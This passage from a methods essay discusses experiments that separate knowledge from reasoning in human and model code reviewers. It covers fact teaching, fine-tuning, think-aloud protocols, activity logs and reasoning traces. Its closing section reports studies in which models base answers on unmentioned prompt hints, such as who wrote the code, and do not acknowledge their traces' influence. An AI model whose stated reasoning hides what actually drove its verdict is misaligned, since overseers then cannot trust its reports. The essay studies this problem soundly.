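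The experimenter should therefore keep teaching until reviewers answer both correctly and quickly, within two seconds, say. If 95% of them then have the unit in mind even in the short review,

P(detect, standard time) = 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665,

P(detect, extra time) = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

The ratio is now 1.29, the same as 0.90 ÷ 0.70, so it reflects inference alone. The gain is also easier to detect, because better reasoning adds 19 points when nearly everyone has the fact, compared with 8 points when only 40% do. The experimenter needs fewer than 80 reviewers per group, instead of about 530, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

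She also needs a group that has not learned the unit. If she left that group untaught, the two groups would also differ in time spent on the library and practice with quizzes, so it would be better to teach both. One group learns facts that include the unit. The other learns the same number of facts about another topic, such as how the library writes its logs, to the same standard of speed. If the second course has no effect on the review, the model gives these results.

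| Facts taught | Detection, standard time | Detection, extra time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the error | 28% | 54% | 1.93 |
| Relevant to the error | 66.5% | 85.5% | 1.29 |

Teaching the unit raises detection by 38.5 points at standard time, and reviewers don't have to search during the review. The table also separates the two effects of extra time. Dividing 1.93 by 1.29 gives 1.5, the factor by which extra time increased the share of first-row reviewers who had the unit in mind (from 40% to 60%). This assumes, as before, that knowledge and reasoning are uncorrelated across reviewers.

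### What teaching changes besides knowledge

A reviewer who learned about timeouts an hour ago may look for timeout errors, much as she would after reading a fact card. The experimenter can weaken this effect by teaching twenty facts, only one of which matters, or by waiting a week before the review, though waiting makes the facts slower to recall. The experimenter can also teach the control group a different fact about timeouts, so that both groups have the topic in mind.

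The course can also train reviewers' reasoning, when it is meant to teach them only knowledge. Answering a quiz question such as "If a program passes 30 to this library, how long will it wait?" gives them practice at much of the inference that the test requires. Suppose this practice raises the share who complete the trace at standard time from 70% to 85%, while the share who complete it with extra time stays at 90%. The ratio of the extra-time share to the standard-time share then falls from 1.29 to 1.06, and the experimenter concludes that reviewers barely need extra time to reason. Her conclusion would be true of the reviewers she trained, but it would not extend to reviewers who do this work every day without that training.

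Asking only for the bare fact has the opposite problem, because people often fail to use what they have just learned. Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Memory access*, describe an earlier experiment by Perfetto, Bransford and Franks that used riddles. One riddle concerns a man who has married twenty women in his town, all still living, without divorcing any of them or breaking the law. Some students had already read clues, such as that a minister marries several people each week. Those told to use the clues did very well, but those who weren't told did no better than students who had never seen them.

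Adams and colleagues tested whether the wording of clues mattered. They had 63 students rate sentences containing the clues for truthfulness and then solve riddles, supposedly for a separate study. Some clues were plain statements, such as that a person walking on frozen water won't fall through. Others posed a small puzzle first, saying that a person walking on water won't fall through "if it is frozen". Students solved 36% of the riddles after plain statements and 51–56% after the puzzle-like ones. In a second experiment, only riddles whose own clues had been puzzle-like showed the benefit, so the students had not just guessed the purpose of the study.

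A speed criterion can't rule out this kind of failure because it tests accessibility in only one of the contexts that matter, when someone asks the reviewer about the unit. She may pass the quiz in a second and still not think of milliseconds while reading `fetch_order`. The puzzle-like wording suggests a remedy, but for code it would mean teaching something like "a program that waits only 30 milliseconds may have been meant to wait 30 seconds", which gives away the error.

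The riddles also suggest a problem with testing memory after the task. Once Adams and colleagues told students that the sentences contained the answers, those who had learned plain statements solved 62% of the new riddles but only 48% of those they had already attempted. Adams and colleagues attribute this to interference from earlier wrong answers. If failing to use a fact makes it harder to recall, an experimenter who analyses only the facts that reviewers still remember after the task will discard some of the failures she wants to study. Asking reviewers a plain question about the unit should cause less interference than showing them the same code again, but the experimenter should also report the results for every fact they knew at the start.

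Recently taught facts are also shallower than expertise. As Barnes and colleagues note, knowledge includes the connections between facts, and the children in their study met each fact only once or twice. An engineer who has spent a day tracking down a timeout bug knows what the bug looks like and which settings files to distrust, as well as the timeout's unit. If a newly taught reviewer misses the error, she may lack these connections rather than reason worse than the engineer. Teaching equalises only the listed facts, so the design tends to exaggerate reasoning limits when the useful knowledge is hard to list.

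### Holding the knowledge constant for models

With language models, an experimenter can also keep the required facts the same and vary how hard they are to apply. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this with exam questions in Korean. They listed the facts behind each source question and had a model write new questions that needed only those facts. In the easiest questions, the text states how the fact applies to the case. At the middle level, the tested model has to judge whether the case meets a rule's condition. At the hardest level, the tested model has to decide which of two or more competing rules governs. After automated checks and human validation, 287 new questions remained.

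Thirty of the source questions had new versions at both higher levels. On these matched sets, the share of errors that three Korean models made by misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3% at the easiest level to 60.0% and then 76.9%. The share caused by missing or false knowledge fell from 41.8% at the easiest level to 14.3% at the hardest. (Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the errors by reading the models' reasoning.)

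The questions are less closely matched than these figures suggest. The three models got about 28% of the hardest matched questions right, so knowledge failures made up roughly 10% of all their answers at that level. At the easiest level, knowledge failures must have made up at least 28%, because Kim and colleagues chose source questions that at least two of the three models got wrong. If the questions needed the same facts, knowledge failures should have been about equally common at both levels. Some of the drop is probably due to choosing questions the models had already failed, since this would favour questions about facts they didn't know.

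In the more convincing test, Kim and colleagues gave the models the needed facts, which were written without access to the questions so that they could not deliberately include the answers. With the facts in the input, seven of the eight models tested got 83–100% of the middle-level questions right, but accuracy on the hardest ones was only 63–94%. Adding statements about how the facts relate to one another, such as which rule is the exception, raised accuracy on the hardest questions by another 3 to 15 points. The remaining errors are good evidence of difficulty in applying knowledge, but they do not show how common that difficulty is, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong. Without added facts, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both the middle-level and the hardest matched questions.

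### Facts in the weights and facts in the input

Putting facts in a model's input is like handing a reviewer a reference card. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, is closer to giving the reviewer a course. Experiments with invented facts show that models can pass a quiz on facts they learned through fine-tuning and still be unable to use them.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But without writing out their reasoning, they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. With written reasoning, they usually combined the facts. Llama 3 8B could also answer some of these questions without written reasoning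 if both facts were in the prompt. An experimenter who had seen only the chance-level result might have concluded that the models could not make the inference.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with biomedical and academic facts. Six models recalled at least 97% of the facts they had learned but correctly chained two of them only 5–18% of the time. The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of a name in the question from one layer to another, without adding any information. Accuracy on the chained questions rose to two to six times its previous level. This gain is an upper bound, because the researchers used the most effective layers they could find for each setting, but it suggests that many of the facts were stored where the model's reasoning could not use them.

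The wording of the quiz matters too. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had first been trained on other countries' capitals in five forms, such as questions and commands. Both copies learned to complete the trained sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied training was right 97.7% of the time and the other was never right. Four times as much training on the new facts made no difference. This is an extreme case of a fact that is available but accessible in very few contexts.

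The kind of memory test affects when a model seems to know something. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition of facts emerge at different points in a model's training. Barnes and colleagues used a picture recognition test to decide when the children in their first experiment had learned the facts. Recall is the safer criterion for a model reviewer that has to think of the unit unprompted.

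Models can usually use facts more easily when the facts are in their input than when they learn them through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways. One set described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the facts in its input and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by adding rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the facts to the training data. That helps build a better model, but it would spoil an experiment on reasoning, because the model would have been trained on the inferences as well as the facts.

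Training on questions raises the same concern. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' original training.

| How the model got the information | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| No new information | 28–33% |
| Fine-tuning on articles about the events | 32–39% |
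| Retrieved passages in the input | 65–75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events | 81–88% |

Fine-tuning on questions worked best, but those models had also practised the test format. Yang, Song and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning the task. The small gain from articles is also hard to interpret, because nobody separately checked how many of the facts the models had learned from them.

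To pre-teach a model reviewer, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies, one on facts that include the unit and the other on the same number of irrelevant facts about the library. She should test recall in several wordings and with reasoning switched off, which is the closest equivalent to a speed criterion. If the first copy passes but still misses the error, she should also put the unit in its input, next to the code. If the copy then finds the error, it may have been able to make the inference after all, or it may have needed the hint that the unit mattered. She can test for the hint's effect by giving the copy a different fact about timeouts instead.

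## Think-aloud protocols, activity logs and reasoning traces

A reviewer who has learned the timeout's unit and still approves `fetch_order` may have read the settings file without noticing the conflict, or she may never have opened it. Her verdict is the same either way, so to find out which happened, an experimenter can record the review itself. Reviewers can say what they are thinking while they work, which produces a think-aloud protocol, or the experimenter can log the files and pages they open.

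### Labelling what a reviewer does

Researchers turn a recording into data by labelling the events in it, which they call coding. Six labels cover most of the timeout review.

| Label | What the reviewer says or does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a fact | Says "this library counts in milliseconds" without having looked it up | Whether she could have said so earlier |
| Searches | Types "client.get timeout units" | What made her suspect the unit |
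| Reads | Opens the page that states the unit | Whether she took in the sentence |
| Draws an inference | Says "so it gives up after 30 milliseconds" | When she worked it out |
| Rereads | Goes back to the settings file | Whether she forgot the value or is checking it |
| Changes the verdict | Withdraws her approval | Which earlier event persuaded her |

The coders who apply the labels need rules for awkward cases before they start. If a reviewer reads "milliseconds" in the documentation and repeats it five minutes later, that doesn't count as recall. A reviewer who says "it'll be seconds" has recalled something false, so coders should also mark whether each fact is true. Coders shouldn't know whether the reviewer found the error, because that could lead them to mistake a vague remark for an inference.

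Suppose Ana and Ben both review the code closed-book. They give a provisional verdict after ten minutes and then have another thirty.

| Minute | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reads `fetch_order` | Reads `fetch_order` and says "milliseconds, this library" |
| 7 | Reads the settings file and says "30 seconds, fine" | Checks how the function builds the web address |
| 10 | Approves the code | Approves the code |
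| 14 | Says "that old bug, it was milliseconds" | Opens the settings file for the first time and says "seconds" |
| 15 | Says "so 30 is far too short" | Says "so 30 is far too short" |
| 16 | Changes her verdict | Changes his verdict |

With extra time, each of them found one more error, so their scores are identical. Ana seems to have needed the time to remember the unit, while Ben needed it to trace the value.

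The evidence about Ben is better because he named the unit in minute 3, which shows he had it in mind then. Ana didn't mention it until minute 14, but she could have thought of it earlier. In general, a remark is decent evidence that someone had a thought, but silence is much weaker evidence that they didn't.

### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Whether talking changes the review depends on what the experimenter asks for. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first have to put nonverbal thoughts, such as images, into words. At Level 3, they explain their thoughts, pick out thoughts of a certain kind, or report things they would not normally attend to. Ericsson and Simon predicted that the first two levels might slow people down slightly but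 would not change the course of their thinking, whereas Level 3 would, because producing the report requires extra thinking.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone voicing her thoughts while multiplying 24 by 36. She says things like "carry the 2" and "one forty four", which hardly make sense to a listener. A reviewer voicing her thoughts might similarly mutter "timeout, 30, passes it on". If she instead says "I'm opening the settings file because the value could be in the wrong unit", she is explaining herself to somebody, and composing that explanation may lead her to find the error.

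When a reviewer goes quiet, the experimenter should say only "keep talking". Asking "Why do you trust that number?" prompts an explanation and also suggests that the number is wrong. Ericsson and Simon recommend practice on simple problems first, because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves. Practice may not be enough, since Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, notes that people trying out products often volunteer explanations even when researchers have asked them only to voice their thoughts.

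### Accuracy, time and silent controls

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task in silence under matching conditions. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If about half of all reviewers find an error, a correlation of that size amounts to a difference of roughly three percentage points in the share who find it. Describing or explaining one's thoughts did improve performance. All the procedures tended to make tasks take longer.

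Thinking aloud may still interfere with some tasks, even though its average effect is near zero. Hertzum cites individual studies in which it impaired performance on spatial tasks, changed how people braked while driving and altered their perception of time, which would be a problem in an experiment on deadlines.

Hertzum also measured the delay in a meta-analysis of tests in which some people thought aloud while using a product and others worked silently and reported their thoughts afterwards. Success rates did not differ significantly. In nine comparisons with 270 users in total, those who thought aloud took 0.43 standard deviations longer. Their average time was 4% to 22% longer, depending on the comparison.

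Thinking aloud is awkward to use when the experiment varies the time limit. If talking makes reviewers take 20% longer, those with a 10-minute limit get only as far as silent reviewers would in 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A reviewer with a 40-minute limit who would have finished silently in 30 minutes finishes in 36 and loses nothing. The detection rates might look like this.

| Invented detection rates | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Gain from extra time |
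|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 28% | 54% | 26 points |
| Thinking aloud | 22% | 53% | 31 points |

An experimenter who had everyone think aloud would overestimate the benefit of extra time by five points. If she included a silent group only at forty minutes, she would find a one-point difference between the groups and conclude that talking was harmless. She needs a silent group at each time limit, both with and without documentation, because talking may interfere more with reading than with tracing.

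That doubles the number of groups, and each would need about 800 reviewers to give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22% and 28%. Few researchers have the resources to transcribe and label 800 reviews. A small think-aloud study therefore can't show that the recording did no harm, so she has to rely on the meta-analysis for that.

### What reviewers leave unsaid

Thinking aloud captures slow recall better than fast recall. In Ericsson and Simon's account, recognising something familiar may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate steps to report. Trying to remember a name that is hard to recall can take tens of seconds or minutes, and people can often report the cues they try. Highly practised steps are also missing from the protocol because people stop attending to them.

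An engineer who has fixed ten timeout bugs may glance at the code and say "that's wrong". The people coding the transcript then have a verdict to label, but no recalled fact or inference before it. If they simply count labels, the engineer seems to have used less knowledge than a beginner who spent five minutes recalling the timeout's unit. The transcript still captures some of an expert's thinking, since experts who think aloud voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning, according to Ericsson and Simon's later article.

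Missed errors raise a more serious problem, because a reviewer who never wonders about the unit says nothing about it. Her protocol looks the same whether she knows the unit, wrongly believes that it is seconds, or has no idea. A quiz after the review can reveal a gap in her knowledge that she never noticed.

Asking her afterwards whether she considered the unit is less useful. She may say yes because a competent reviewer would have considered it. Ericsson and Simon attribute many inaccurate reports to asking people about things they never attended to, which forces them to infer what they must have thought. They trust a detail offered unprompted more than a "yes" to a leading question.

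### Records that don't require talking

The experimenter can avoid slowing the review by letting people work in silence and collecting other evidence.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed report | Thoughts and reasons that the reviewer remembers | Thoughts she has forgotten, and which reasons she made up afterwards |
| Browser log | Her queries, the pages she opened and how long each stayed open | Whether she read or believed a page, and anything she recalled |
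| Screen recording | The order in which she opened files, scrolled and typed | Where on the screen she was looking |
| Eye tracking | Which lines she looked at, in what order and for how long | Whether she understood a line or connected it with another |

Delayed reports seem fairly truthful about what people looked at. Hertzum describes a study by Guan and others in which 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned matched a record of their eye movements. Another 9% were misstatements, and 3% were fabrications that did not appear in the record. But these figures cover only what people mentioned, and they may have left out a great deal.

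Replaying the screen can help people remember more, but in the timeout case it would also show the reviewer the settings file again, and she might notice the conflict for the first time while watching. Reporting can also affect later work. In another study that Hertzum cites, people who reported after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than those who waited until the end of the session. An experimenter who gives reviewers ten functions should probably collect the reports at the end, even though reviewers will remember less about the first function.

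Browser logs are easy to collect and don't interfere with the review. A log of the 20-minute searches in Recchia and colleagues' study, for instance, could show which pages the freelancers opened, but not why they trusted GPT-4 more afterwards. Closed-book reviewers leave no browser log, so logs can't show how their work differed from that of open-book reviewers.

Eye tracking can supply some of the missing evidence. If a reviewer never looks at the comment "seconds" in the settings file, that is good evidence that she did not complete the trace, unless she already knew what the file said. If she looks at it for half a second, she may or may not have taken it in. The equipment also makes the review less natural. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had to test all their participants in one room under constant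 lighting and ask them to avoid large head movements.

### Real reviews and agreement between coders

Few researchers have recorded what people think during real code reviews. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers over video calls as they thought aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines. The interviewer mostly kept quiet and saved questions for the end of each review.

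Reviewers typically gathered context before inspecting the code. They judged a change by comparing it with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. This suggests one way to miss the timeout error, since a reviewer with no expectations about units has nothing to compare the 30 with. The transcript labels separated reviewers' existing knowledge from the sources they consulted, which is close to what an experimenter would want here. But the reviewers worked on real changes with no planted errors, so we can't use the study to identify which thoughts distinguish a reviewer who catches an error from one who misses it.

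One of the ten reviewers said he had been very aware of being watched and might have been more thorough than usual. One author collected and analysed the data, and another checked the transcripts and excerpts from three of the 25 sessions. This check can catch mistakes, but it is weaker than having two people label the same transcript independently and measuring how often they agree.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, did measure agreement, using reasoning that GPT-4o had written while deciding whether pieces of code contained a bug. Three experts independently judged whether the reasoning was correct in each of 252 cases. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

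κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of coders and P_e is the agreement they would reach by labelling at random in the same proportions. The experts had to resolve disagreements in about nine cases. Even in those cases one pair out of three agreed, so P_o was about 0.976. They judged 153 cases correct and 99 incorrect in the end, which makes P_e about 0.523. Kappa is then 0.453 ÷ 0.477, or 0.95, the figure that Li and colleagues report.

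Agreement that high is unusual, and it was on a yes-or-no judgment about finished text. Coders would probably agree less often on whether a mumbled "milliseconds" was recalled, guessed or inferred. They can also agree and be wrong, for example if they all mistake a lucky guess for recall.

### Adding a record to a randomised comparison

Records of participants' activity can add to an experiment's results, as in Tang and colleagues' study. They asked 28 participants to check and repair Java code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The code had known bugs, and they told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written it. A plug-in logged participants' actions in the code editor and their eye movements. The informed group did better, searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher workload.

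Tang and colleagues assigned the information at random, so they can attribute all these differences to it, although groups of 14 make the estimates imprecise. Without the logs, they would have known only that informed participants did better. But they did not assign the extra searching at random, so they cannot tell whether it helped informed participants do better, or whether suspicion made those participants read every line more carefully and the extra searching made no difference.

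The same problem would arise in the timeout review. Suppose 60 out of 100 reviewers open the settings file and 45 of them find the error, while none of the other 40 do. Reviewers who know the unit have more reason to open the file, so the 75% success rate among those who opened it may not hold for everyone. If the other 40 don't know the unit, making them open the file would not help them find the error. A recorded step can be a sign of knowledge or a cause of success, and the only way to find out what it contributes is to vary whether reviewers take it.

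The records are still useful. If reviewers given forty minutes all stopped after twelve, a null result is weak evidence about their reasoning. If half the documentation group never reached the page that gives the unit, the experimenter has learned why the documentation helped so little. She can also treat a recorded event as an outcome. If she assigns time limits at random, she can estimate how much a longer limit raises the share of reviewers who open the settings file, but not how many of the additional detections came from opening it.

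### Reasoning traces as evidence

A language model that reasons before answering produces a reasoning trace for every review, which is something like a think-aloud protocol. But the trace has no silent control, because a person can keep thinking without talking, whereas a model with reasoning switched off also loses the computation that the extra tokens provided.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithfulness differs from validity, which is whether the reasoning is correct. A model that writes "the library counts in seconds" and approves `fetch_order` for that reason has produced a faithful trace that contains a false statement. Such a trace would help an experimenter diagnose why the model missed an error.

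Many traces are less helpful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model reviewer might approve the code because of a comment that a senior engineer wrote it, while mentioning only timeouts in its trace. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites work showing that researchers can sometimes decode the answer before the reasoning begins. Filler improves some answers too, although it contains no reasoning.

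A correct verdict does not show that the reasoning trace behind it is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial school-level maths problems in which a program can check every step. It argues that if correct answers often come with invalid traces, the traces are not straightforward evidence of how the model reasoned. Questioning the model afterwards does not easily solve this problem, because *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that models do not acknowledge the influence of their own traces.

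Traces are probably more trustworthy on difficult reviews. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If a model finds the timeout error only with reasoning switched on, its trace is more likely to reflect how it found the error.

Researchers have begun to sort reasoning traces into steps, much as they sort human protocols. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a language model to give each sentence one of eight labels, including "fact retrieval" and "active computation". Fact retrieval covers recalled facts and formulas as well as details of the problem. "The library counts in milliseconds" and "the settings file says 30" would therefore get the same label, although only the first draws on the model's parametric knowledge. An experimenter can easily split this label for a model, because she has the entire input and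 can check whether a fact was in it.

Judging whether each step is correct also takes knowledge. A judge that doesn't know a timeout's unit, for example, can't tell whether the model recalled it correctly. Li and colleagues examined 1,069 cases in which automatic methods had misjudged reasoning about code. In the cases where the method had failed to check claims against evidence such as library documentation, 85.4% were faulty reasoning that it had accepted as sound.

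The experimenter can also edit a trace, which she can't do with a person's thoughts. *Computation, Not Memory* lists several established tests, such as cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, or regenerating a single step to see how much the answer depends on it. She could change "milliseconds" to "seconds" in the model's reasoning, let it continue from there, and repeat this many times with and without the change. If the model approves the code far more often with the change, the written fact was influencing its verdict.

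If the verdict stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have recalled the unit again from its weights. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) had a similar problem. It looked for steps where the probability of the model's answer jumped, and predicted that cutting the trace there would do more damage than cutting it elsewhere, but it did slightly less. One explanation it offers is that the model could work out the same answer again from the text before the jump.
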